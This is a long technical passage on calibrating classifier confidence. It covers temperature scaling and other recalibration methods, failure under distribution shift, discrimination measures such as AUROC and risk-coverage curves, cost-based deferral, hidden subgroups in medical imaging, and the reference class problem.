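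This example also shows how isotonic regression overfits. Based on two correct outputs, it assigns a corrected confidence of 1 to every new output with a confidence of 0.90 or more. If one of these new outputs is wrong, its log loss is infinite. The method needs many cases, especially at the highest and lowest confidences.

When there are more than two classes, developers often apply either method to each class separately and then choose the class with the highest corrected probability. This can change the network's answer, whereas temperature scaling never does.

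### How much correction helps

These are Guo and colleagues' results for the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with 5,000 images to fit each correction and 10,000 to test it:

| | ECE | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.53% | 27.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.26% | 27.83% |
| Histogram binning | 2.66% | 34.78% |
| Isotonic regression | 4.99% | 28.41% |
| Matrix scaling | 25.49% | 38.77% |

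Matrix scaling extends Platt scaling by letting every class's logit affect every other class's corrected logit. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 numbers to fit, about twice the number of images available for fitting them, and it made the confidence worse. Histogram binning improved the ECE but led to wrong answers on about 7% more of the images, which the ECE does not measure.

Temperature scaling can also correct underconfidence. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ECE on ImageNet from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt, initially the worse calibrated of the two, was slightly better calibrated after correction.

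*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested dozens of calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data. It ranked the methods by improvement in Brier score, which reflects both the gain in calibration and any damage to the predictions. Smooth methods related to Platt scaling did best. Binning did well on ECE but often made the predictions worse overall.

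Correction nearly always helped image networks, but on one large group of two-class problems with data in tables, no method consistently improved on leaving the probabilities uncorrected. The image results are less certain because they come from only 41 of the experiments. The comparison did not include language models, which a later section covers.

Flexible methods can do well if penalties or enough data keep them from fitting noise. In *CalArena*, the best method on average for more than two classes was a form of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the numbers of cases and classes. Ordinary matrix scaling, which fits just as many parameters, did little better than temperature scaling. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that, with two classes, a more flexible method beat simpler ones only when there were enough cases to fit it. For a developer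 with a few hundred cases, temperature or Platt scaling is the safer choice.

Because miscalibration is so easy to correct, there is seldom a good reason to choose a less accurate network for its calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks for use where a person takes over the low-confidence cases. One was eight percentage points more accurate, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the person took over more than 70% of cases.

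All of these methods adjust confidence to match the recorded labels. Network C from the second section was right 95% of the time but matched only 90.5% of the labels, so recalibration would make its average confidence too low.

### When correction fails on new data

A correction fitted on one set of cases is suitable for new cases only if the network's confidence is wrong in the same way on both. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted the temperature on clean images, then tested the networks on images with blur, noise and other distortions, in 16 types and five strengths. The corrected networks were well calibrated on clean and slightly distorted images, but their ECE rose sharply as the distortions became stronger. When the researchers randomly replaced some input values in data on ad clicks, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than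 no correction.

Hekler and colleagues repeated the test with newer networks and 19 types of distortion. The older networks became more overconfident as the distortions grew. For the newer ones, ECE fell at first, even though accuracy also fell. These networks had started out underconfident, and distortion tends to reduce accuracy more than it reduces confidence, which partly corrected the underconfidence.

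Recalibration removes that margin. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clean images, with a mean confidence of 77%. Recalibration raises its mean confidence to 86%. On blurred images, accuracy falls to 65%, and mean confidence falls to 66% without recalibration or 76% with it, so recalibration widens the gap from 1 point to 11. In the real tests, EVA's ECE at the two strongest levels of distortion was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

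Undistorted photographs can cause the same problem. Hekler and colleagues tested correction on the ImageNet replication described in the second section and on a harder set of 7,500 photographs, which other researchers had picked because a ResNet got them wrong. Correction improved ConvNeXt's confidence estimates on the replication but worsened them on the harder set. It worsened EVA's estimates on both sets. It improved the estimates of the ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both, although less on the harder set. These older networks may have fared better because their correction lowers confidence, which is at least the right direction when accuracy drops.

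They also fine-tuned four of the networks on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and scans of the retina. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, so the ranking on ordinary photographs did not hold for medical images. Correction worked about as well on skin lesions as on photographs, but less well on the other three datasets. Too little data can't fully explain the weaker results, because although the ultrasound set has only 780 images, the retina set has more than 109,000.

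When Hekler and colleagues distorted the skin images, ConvNeXt's calibration got worse along with its accuracy, as it had for older networks on ImageNet. They conclude that ConvNeXt's robustness on ordinary photographs came from training on huge numbers of similar ones, not from its design. A hospital that adapts such a network can't assume it will stay robust.

The most reliable remedy is to label a random sample from the new population and refit the correction on it. A few hundred cases can be enough to fit a single temperature, but not a separate correction for each of many bins. The sample also needs the right mix of cases. For example, the adapted CLIP model's confidence was too low on familiar classes and too high on new ones, so no single temperature could correct both.

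*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* chooses, without labels, the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities on the new images closest to those of a second network. This works only if the second network's confidence is about right on the new images, which nobody can check without labels.

### Changing the training or combining several networks

Developers can also try to prevent miscalibration during training, for example by penalizing very confident outputs. According to *h-calibration* (2025), such methods lack strong theoretical guarantees and require retraining the network. Berta and colleagues propose a smaller change. After each pass through the training data, the developer fits a temperature and records the validation loss with that correction. The developer then keeps the version with the lowest corrected loss and applies its temperature. On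 three image datasets, this gave a lower test loss than choosing the version by its uncorrected loss and correcting it afterwards. Results on small datasets were less clear.

An ensemble averages the class probabilities of several networks, each trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. If three networks give "shirt" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30, the ensemble gives it 0.75. The disagreement lowers the confidence, which is useful because networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar cases.

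In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures, and their lead in calibration grew as the distortions became stronger. One larger network did not have the same effect. The ensembles' calibration still got worse with distortion, and another method did better on images of handwritten digits. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes ensembles as the de facto gold standard for this purpose, but notes that their advantage shrinks if developers calibrate the individual networks properly.

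The main drawback is that training and running five networks takes about five times as much computing as one. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks were enough to get most of the gain.

Averaging can also make confidence too low. A network's confidence is the highest probability it gives to any class. Each member gives the ensemble's chosen class at most that probability, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members. If five calibrated networks are each right 80% of the time and their ensemble is right 83% of the time, the ensemble's mean confidence is still at most 80%. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that averaging usually harms calibration when the members are already calibrated or underconfident. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), an ensemble that forecasts El Niño was underconfident although its members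 were well calibrated, and temperature scaling corrected the underconfidence.

The correction should therefore be based on the ensemble's own results. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reached this conclusion from theory and from tests on CIFAR-100. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared ways of calibrating an ensemble on images, text, tables and molecules. On images, fitting a separate temperature for each network improved the individual networks but worsened the ensemble's calibration. Fitting one temperature to the whole ensemble usually worked better, although the gains were often modest and it sometimes harmed calibration on the molecules. In most of their tests, reserving only 1% to 5% of the data for this step worked best, because a larger share left too little for training.

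Members of an ensemble also share their training data, so they can all make the same mistake. If five networks are trained on the chest X-rays described in the third section, all five may rely on the hospital's metal markers and give the same wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

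## Test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

Network F, from the section on calibration, gives every output a confidence of 0.90, the network's average accuracy. This makes it perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user find the 100 wrong outputs among 1,000. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes using a constant confidence like this as a way to cheat calibration. To decide which outputs to check, a user needs confidence that tends to be higher on right outputs than on wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and most recalibration methods do little to improve it.

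### Four sets of confidences for one classifier

*What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?*, a 2026 article on the blog of the machine learning conference ICLR, considers four sets of confidences for the outputs of an image classifier that is right on half of its images. In three of the sets, half of the images get a higher confidence than the other half.

| Confidence in each half | Share right in each half | Calibrated | Accuracy on the half with higher confidence |
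|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% and 40% | Yes | 60% |
| 0.5 throughout | 50% | Yes | No such half |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% and 20% | Yes | 80% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 80% and 20% | No | 80% |

Suppose a user accepts the half of the outputs with higher confidence and passes the rest to a person, which is called deferral. Although all three sets are perfectly calibrated, 60% of the accepted outputs are right with the first set, 50% with the second, and 80% with the third. With the second set, the user can only choose images at random.

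The fourth set has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.30, but it is as good as the third for choosing which images to accept. However, the user needs labelled images to find the right threshold. Someone who wants 80% accuracy and treats these confidences as accurate probabilities would accept every image, because the average confidence is 0.80, but only 50% of the predictions would be correct.

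### The area under the ROC curve

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the AUC from the third section, with right and wrong outputs in place of positive and negative cases. The curve plots the share of right outputs a user accepts against the share of wrong ones as the confidence threshold falls. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the area as the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and perfect separation gives 1. The four sets above have AUROCs of 0.60, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.80.

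Network E, the running example, had these results:

| Confidence | Right outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 665 | 35 |
| 0.90 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.70 | 75 | 25 |

There are 900 × 100 = 90,000 ways to pair a right output with a wrong one. The right output has the higher confidence in 665 × 65 + 160 × 25 = 47,225 pairs, and the two are tied in another 31,550. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (47,225 + 15,775)/90,000 = 0.70. Its 95% interval is about 0.65 to 0.75, and most of that uncertainty comes from having only 100 wrong outputs.

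A low AUROC doesn't always mean the confidences are wrong. Network A from the first section was right 90% of the time on both easy and hard cases. If every case has a 90% chance of being right, a confidence of 0.90 is correct for each of them, but the AUROC is 0.5. If network B gave confidences that matched its accuracy, 0.99 on easy cases and 0.54 on hard ones, its AUROC would be 0.90. A network can reach a higher AUROC only if something in the input distinguishes the cases it will get right from those it will get wrong.

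AUROC also does not measure how many errors a network makes. A network with 99% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5 may be far more useful than one with 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.8, so it is best to report both.

Published AUROCs vary with the task. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed studies of language models answering factual questions and found that most AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.85. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models built to make decisions, reports values from 0.80 to 0.96.

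### Error against the share of cases answered

A user who plans to defer some cases can get a more direct answer from a plot of the error rate among accepted outputs against the share of cases accepted. To draw it, a developer sorts held-out outputs from highest to lowest confidence and accepts more and more of them. Papers usually call this a risk-coverage curve. For network E, it passes through these points:

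| Outputs accepted | Share of cases | Error rate | Error rate with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.99 | 70% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Confidence 0.90 or more | 90% | 8.3% | 0% |
| All | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The last column shows a limit that *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses as a benchmark. If a network with 90% accuracy ranked every right output above every wrong one, it could answer 90% of cases without an error. Real networks fall short partly because their confidence scores rank cases in the wrong order, and partly because some inputs are ambiguous. For example, no ranking method can identify in advance which of the blurry photos in the first section show shirts.

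Meeting a strict error target can require withholding many right answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28% of them, and that share fell below 5% only when the AUROC reached about 0.95.

The curve applies only to the population in the test. Rabanser and Papernot compared networks on clean and distorted photographs and tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital system. The gap between the real curve and the perfect one grew as the images shifted further from the original data. A threshold that gave a 5% error rate in validation may therefore give a much higher one in use.

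### Splitting the Brier score

Network E had a better Brier score than network F despite its worse calibration. We can see why by splitting the score into three parts. Suppose a developer sorts *N* outputs into groups, and group *k* has *n*ₖ outputs, a mean confidence of *p*ₖ and a share *o*ₖ of right outputs. If *o* is the overall accuracy, then

- calibration error = the sum of (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²
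- resolution = the sum of (*n*ₖ/*N*) × (*o*ₖ − *o*)²
- uncertainty = *o*(1 − *o*)
- Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution is large when some groups are right much more often than others. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. For network E, the calculation is:

calibration error = 0.7 × 0.04² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.0034

resolution = 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.0060

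uncertainty = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0900.

Network E's Brier score is 0.0034 − 0.0060 + 0.0900 = 0.0874. Network F has the same uncertainty but no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.0900. Network E does better because its resolution is larger than its calibration error. Its resolution is still small compared with that of a perfect ranking with the right confidences, which would have a resolution of 0.09 and a Brier score of zero.

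*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the parts of the score by comparing three forecasts. Recalibrating network E lowers its score by 0.0034, to 0.0840, and that decrease is the calibration error. Giving every output the average accuracy instead, as network F does, raises the score by 0.0060, to 0.0900, and that increase is the resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can remove calibration error but can't improve resolution.

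The split is exact only if all outputs in a group have the same confidence. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, sorting 350 predictions into ten groups left a discrepancy of up to about 0.002. For network E, an error of that size would be more than half the calibration term.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used the split to compare ways of getting a confidence from small language models. On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, two of the methods had these results:

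| | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among ten answers to the same question | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had only half the resolution, but a developer who looked only at ECE would choose it. Its ECE was low mainly because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

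### When to defer a case

Whether to defer a case depends on what an error and a review cost. Suppose using a wrong output costs 50 and having a person review a case costs 4, and the person always finds the right answer. If an output has probability *q* of being right, using it costs 50 × (1 − *q*) on average. Reviewing is cheaper when

50 × (1 − *q*) > 4, which means *q* < 0.92.

In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error). If reviewers also make mistakes, the average cost of a review rises and the threshold falls. If they are wrong on 3% of cases, a review costs 4 + 0.03 × 50 = 5.50 on average, and the threshold is 0.89.

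In network E's top group, 95% of outputs are right, so the user should accept them. The other two groups are right 80% and 75% of the time, so a person should review them. The data are sufficient for this decision, because the 95% interval for each group lies entirely on one side of 0.92. These are the costs for all 1,000 cases:

| Policy | Cost of errors | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
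| Review nothing | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Review everything | 0 | 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Review the two lower groups | 35 × 50 = 1,750 | 300 × 4 = 1,200 | 2,950 |
| Review only the wrong outputs | 0 | 100 × 4 = 400 | 400 |

The last policy would need perfect discrimination. With network F, the best policy is to review everything, because its confidence of 0.90 is below the threshold. Network G gives every output 0.99, so a user who trusts that confidence would review nothing and pay 5,000. In this example, good calibration saves 1,000 because the user reviews everything instead of nothing, and network E's discrimination saves another 1,050.

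Network E's miscalibration happens to do no harm at these costs, because its stated confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70 fall on the same sides of the 0.92 threshold as the true frequencies. If a review cost 8, the threshold would be 0.84. A user who trusted the stated 0.90 would then accept the middle group, although only 80% of it is right, and the total cost would be 4,550 instead of 4,150.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that applying the cost threshold to recalibrated confidence is the best decision rule when confidence is the only information available. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, adjusting the threshold on the original confidence works equally well. Either way, the developer needs labelled cases to measure how accuracy varies with confidence.

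Neither method helps when cases with very different chances of being right share the same confidence. If network B gave every output a confidence of 0.90, it would be calibrated, and the user would review everything at a cost of 4,000. Someone who could tell easy cases from hard ones would accept the easy ones, with 8 errors, and review the 200 hard ones, at a total cost of 1,200. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to estimate the range of this kind of loss, so that a developer can judge whether further training is worthwhile.

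### What calibration provides without new labels

According to the ICLR article, research on calibration has blurred the difference between average accuracy and decisions about single cases. Its main example is the introduction to Guo and colleagues' 2017 paper. In it, they write that a diagnostic network should pass cases to doctors when its confidence is low, and then present calibration as the way to do this. A reader could conclude that a calibrated network will have low confidence when it is wrong. Minderer and colleagues use a similar medical example.

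According to the article, papers from around the 1980s noted that a forecaster who always predicts the average is calibrated but useless. Later researchers mostly studied two-class problems, where they also routinely measured discrimination. With many classes, they began to ask whether the top answer was right, and accuracy doesn't measure how well confidence predicts that.

The criticism is correct about ranking, as network F shows. But handing over cases "when confidence is low" also requires someone to decide what counts as low, and calibration helps with that. If confidence is calibrated, a hospital can set the threshold from its costs alone and change it when the costs change, without collecting new labels. The article includes this use, with the example of a bank that sets the highest risk of default at which a loan is still profitable.

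Calibrated confidence can also be used to forecast the number of errors in a batch of unlabelled cases. The forecast is the sum of 1 minus the confidence for each output. Suppose network E's recalibrated confidence is 0.95 on 500 new cases, 0.80 on 300 and 0.75 on 200. The expected number of errors is 25 + 60 + 50 = 135. A forecast based on validation accuracy would be 100, because it ignores that the new batch has fewer high-confidence cases than the validation set. The original confidences would give an even lower forecast of 95.

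If a network is calibrated, its resolution equals the variance of its confidence, so a user can also tell from unlabelled cases how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The article's first three sets of confidences have variances of 0.01, 0 and 0.09. The article goes a little too far when it describes calibration and discrimination as orthogonal. Either can be good without the other, but calibration makes it possible to measure discrimination without labels.

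These benefits last only while the confidence stays calibrated, and a distribution shift can break that calibration. A user who already has labelled cases from the population where the network will be used can choose a threshold directly by comparing the consequences of different thresholds on those cases, and then calibration adds little to the decision.

### Calibration methods that make deferral worse

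Temperature scaling changes the ranking of outputs only slightly. The order stays the same with two classes but sometimes changes with more. For example, logits of 2.8, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.89, and logits of 2, 0 and −10 give 0.88. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.67 and 0.73, so the order reverses. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved ECE but left the gap to a perfect ranking almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can reorder the outputs. Histogram binning tends to make the ranking worse because it creates ties within each bin.

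Some training methods improve calibration but damage the ranking much more. The most studied is label smoothing, which developers often use because it can raise accuracy. It takes a small amount from the labelled class's target probability, which would otherwise be 1, and divides that amount equally among all the classes, including the labelled one. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others.

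Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2021), in *Unified Evaluation Of Neural Network Calibration & Refinement*, compared this with ordinary training and with a method called correctness ranking loss, which trains a network to rank its right outputs above its wrong ones. These are the results on two sets of small photographs:

| | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
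| Ordinary training | 19.1% | 0.852 | 5.4% | 0.925 |
| Label smoothing | 5.8% | 0.815 | 7.4% | 0.824 |
| Correctness ranking loss | 12.5% | 0.881 | 1.9% | 0.926 |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing greatly improved calibration but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, it worsened both calibration and separation. On a third dataset, it halved the expected calibration error and barely changed AUROC, which measures separation, so the size of the harm to separation varies.

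*Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports similar harm from several methods. On CIFAR-10, mixup reduced a 110-layer network's ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% but also lowered its AUROC from 0.908 to 0.869. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC to 0.819. The methods reduced confidence in right answers, so it overlapped more with confidence in wrong ones. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports that many out-of-distribution detectors were also worse than ordinary softmax confidence at picking out wrong answers, so using a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs does not replace testing whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

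Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, confirmed the harm on ImageNet and on street scenes. With any of their label-smoothed networks, a user would have had to defer almost every ImageNet image to keep errors to 1%. They also tested networks on a mixture of ImageNet photographs and sketches, accepting only the 10% of outputs with the highest confidence. Of the 9,088 accepted outputs, 168 were wrong with ordinary training, 470 with label smoothing at a strength of 0.1, and 905 at 0.3.

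They trace the problem to how label smoothing changes the training steps. Compared with ordinary training, it pushes down the highest logit by an amount proportional to

*a* × (probability that the output is right − 1/*K*),

where *a* is the smoothing strength and *K* is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the push is almost twice as strong on an output with a 95% chance of being right as on one with a 50% chance. Outputs that are likely to be right lose more confidence than those that are likely to be wrong, and some of the wrong ones end up above them in the ranking.

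The same analysis suggests dividing the logits by a measure of their overall size and ranking outputs by the largest result instead of by softmax confidence. In Xia and colleagues' tests, this recovered most of the lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones in label-smoothed networks, but made little difference to networks with ordinary training. The resulting score isn't a probability, so developers still have to recalibrate it before comparing it with a cost threshold.

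Some researchers disagree that calibration methods are generally harmful. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that, with the right techniques, calibration can help detect errors in certain tasks. Correctness ranking loss improved calibration in Singh and colleagues' tests without reducing discrimination on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, so the two aims don't have to conflict. But developers still propose label smoothing to improve calibration, for example in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025). A user who plans to defer uncertain cases should therefore ask for the error rate among the share of cases they intend to accept, even if the network's ECE is low.

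## Judge how far a group frequency applies to a single case

A calibrated confidence is how often the network is right across all predictions with that confidence. The single case a user is judging also belongs to other groups, such as patients of the same age or scans from the same machine. The network may be right more often in some of these groups than in others, so the user has to decide which group's frequency to apply.

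### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Network F from the previous section was right on 900 of 1,000 cases and gave every output a confidence of 0.90. Suppose 20 of those cases are of a rare kind that it gets right only half the time. It is then right on 890 of the other 980, or 90.8%, so leaving out the rare cases would hardly change its accuracy. A developer who knew about the rare kind could test it separately, but the data often don't record which cases belong to it.

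Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays. One of them is pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. While reviewing the network's errors, a radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded which cases had a drain, and the results were very different for the two groups:

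| | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall AUC was as high as 0.87 because 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. But patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not measure calibration. However, if the network gave positive outputs the same confidence in both groups, that confidence could be right on average but far too high for patients without a drain.

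They found a smaller gap in a network that detects hip fractures, which had an AUC of 0.994. The network caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures in the test set were subtle, so they barely affect the overall figure.

Developers can look for such groups in several ways. An expert can list the subtypes in advance and label the test cases by subtype, but this works only for subtypes the expert thinks of. Someone can look for a pattern in the errors, as the radiologist did. A program can also sort the cases into clusters by the network's internal values and compare the clusters' error rates. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method did not separate a subgroup that they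 already knew the network did badly on.

More recent work has not removed the difficulty. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical networks fail don't always match the information that developers have about patients. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), clustering can fail because training leads deep networks to discard details such as how a machine acquired the image, so their internal values may not contain the feature that the failing cases share.

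Grouping cases by the usual characteristics can overlook the one most relevant to errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* tested networks that classify regions of mammograms. The networks missed more abnormalities where the breast tissue was distorted, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly related to missed abnormalities, so a check by race alone would not have revealed the higher miss rate in distorted tissue.

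### One case, several frequencies

Even when the data record every relevant group, a case can belong to several of them. Suppose network F was right this often on its 1,000 cases:

| Group | Cases | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 88% to 92% |
| Over 70 | 200 | 170 | 85% | 79% to 89% |
| Scanned on the newer machine | 100 | 96 | 96% | 90% to 98% |
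| Over 70 and scanned on the newer machine | 12 | 9 | 75% | 47% to 91% |

A 75-year-old scanned on the newer machine belongs to all four groups. The last group matches this patient best, but it has so few cases that the true share could be anywhere from a half to nine tenths. Adding the patient's sex and weight might leave no cases at all. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose frequency someone uses as the probability for a single case.

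*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a court that had to estimate how much heroin a man named Charles Shonubi had smuggled into the United States on eight trips. Officials had measured the amount only on the last trip. A government statistician based an estimate on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. But Shonubi also lived in New Jersey and worked as a toll collector, and an estimate based on smugglers in general, or on smugglers from New Jersey, would have been different.

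Chang and colleagues also cite a comparison of three validated scores for heart disease risk. Guidelines recommend aspirin for people at high risk but not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every theory of probability informative enough to guide what people believe and do faces this problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. He divides the problem into two questions. The first is whether a case has a single true probability. He answers that probabilities are always conditional, so a patient has one probability given that she is over 70 and another given the newer machine. The second is which of these probabilities to act on, and he concedes that this remains unsolved.

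### Whether a single case has its own probability

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) asks what could count as "the risk" that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can find people of Sam's age, sex and smoking habits and use the share of them who die within a year. Dawid calls this an individualized risk. He agrees it is useful, but it changes with the characteristics the insurer picks, and it ignores everything else the insurer knows about Sam.

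Dawid sees little evidence that the frequency would settle at some value as the insurer added more characteristics. Such evidence is hard to collect because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. With enough detail, even a coin toss might become predictable, and the probability of heads would then be 0 or 1.

Dawid then reverses the approach, starting with a forecaster who gives each case its own probability and testing those probabilities against groups. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated overall but not on the odd days alone. The strictest version of the test requires calibration in every group that someone could select using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Dawid shows that if two forecasters with the same information both pass, their probabilities must converge as the number of cases grows.

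This gives each case an essentially unique probability, but only relative to a body of information. A doctor who has read the patient's notes has more information than a network given only the scan, so their probabilities can differ without either being wrong. The result also applies only in the limit of infinitely many cases. Forecasts that pass may not exist, and computing them is usually impossible.

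Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the common fairness argument that if a risk score is calibrated separately for black and white defendants, a given score means the same for any defendant of either race. Hu objects that each defendant also has an age, a sex and a history, and that the score may be miscalibrated in the groups these define. Requiring calibration within every group wouldn't help, because only a perfect predictor can achieve it. Any predictor that makes mistakes is miscalibrated in the group consisting of exactly the cases it gets wrong. For example, a network might give all the outputs in that group a confidence of 0.90, although none of them is right.

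Dawid's test excludes that group because nobody can identify it before the outcomes are known. But Hu's main point does not depend on that group. A developer who reports calibration by race has chosen race as the reference class and still needs a reason why race, rather than age, is the right one for the person concerned.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, replies that there is no true probability to look for. Every probability comes from a prediction method, which is a choice of what to record about a situation and a rule for turning that record into a number. He argues that this is true even in a casino. Roulette odds are calculated on the assumption that nobody can predict the wheel better than by treating all numbers alike, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that did.

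On this view, probabilities are useful because calibrated ones add up to the number of events, as in the previous section's forecast of errors. People should therefore choose a method that is calibrated on the sets of cases they care about, and Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. He also rejects Hájek's claim that naming the group is enough to determine the probability, since two mortality tables can give different death rates for the same kind of person. In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Höltgen thinks she could call this her own risk, as long as she understood that another method might give a different number.

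Höltgen's account works well for a hospital or an insurer, which makes many decisions with similar stakes, but less well for a patient who has to make one grave decision. She cares about a single case, and a prediction for a single case can be calibrated only if it is 0 or 1. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to expect for a few high-stakes choices, and suggests being more cautious with them.

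He does think that good calibration in the past gives some support to a single prediction. If a method's predictions were too high by 20 percentage points on average across a population, his bound implies that the average error would be below 5 points in at most about 11% of random samples of 200 cases, and in at most about 0.4% of samples of 500. A method that looks calibrated on a large random sample is therefore unlikely to be far off on average, although it can still be far off for one patient.

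### Equally accurate models that disagree

The choice of model has the same effect as the choice of group. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 cases in four groups of 25. Four simple rules each get a different group wrong, so each is right on 75 cases, and no other rule of the same type does better. But exactly one of the four rules is wrong on any given case, so the answer for every case depends on which rule someone picks.

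Marx and colleagues examined eight sets of criminal justice records, most of them used to predict whether a person would be arrested again. For each set, they found the most accurate linear model, which adds up weighted facts about a person, and searched for others whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. In records of people scored with COMPAS, a risk tool used by American courts, a single competing model changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Across the eight sets, that second share ranged from 4% to 53%. In predictions of violent crime, the share of people who could get a different prediction was 72.9% among African Americans and 37.2% among white people.

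These rates are high partly because the best COMPAS model was wrong about a third of the time. With two classes, two models can disagree only where one of them is wrong. If one is wrong on 10% of cases and the other on 11%, they can disagree on at most 21%. The rates also depend on how researchers search for models. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models with different settings, only 10% of people could get a different prediction, instead of 44%. All these results come from linear models evaluated on their training data.

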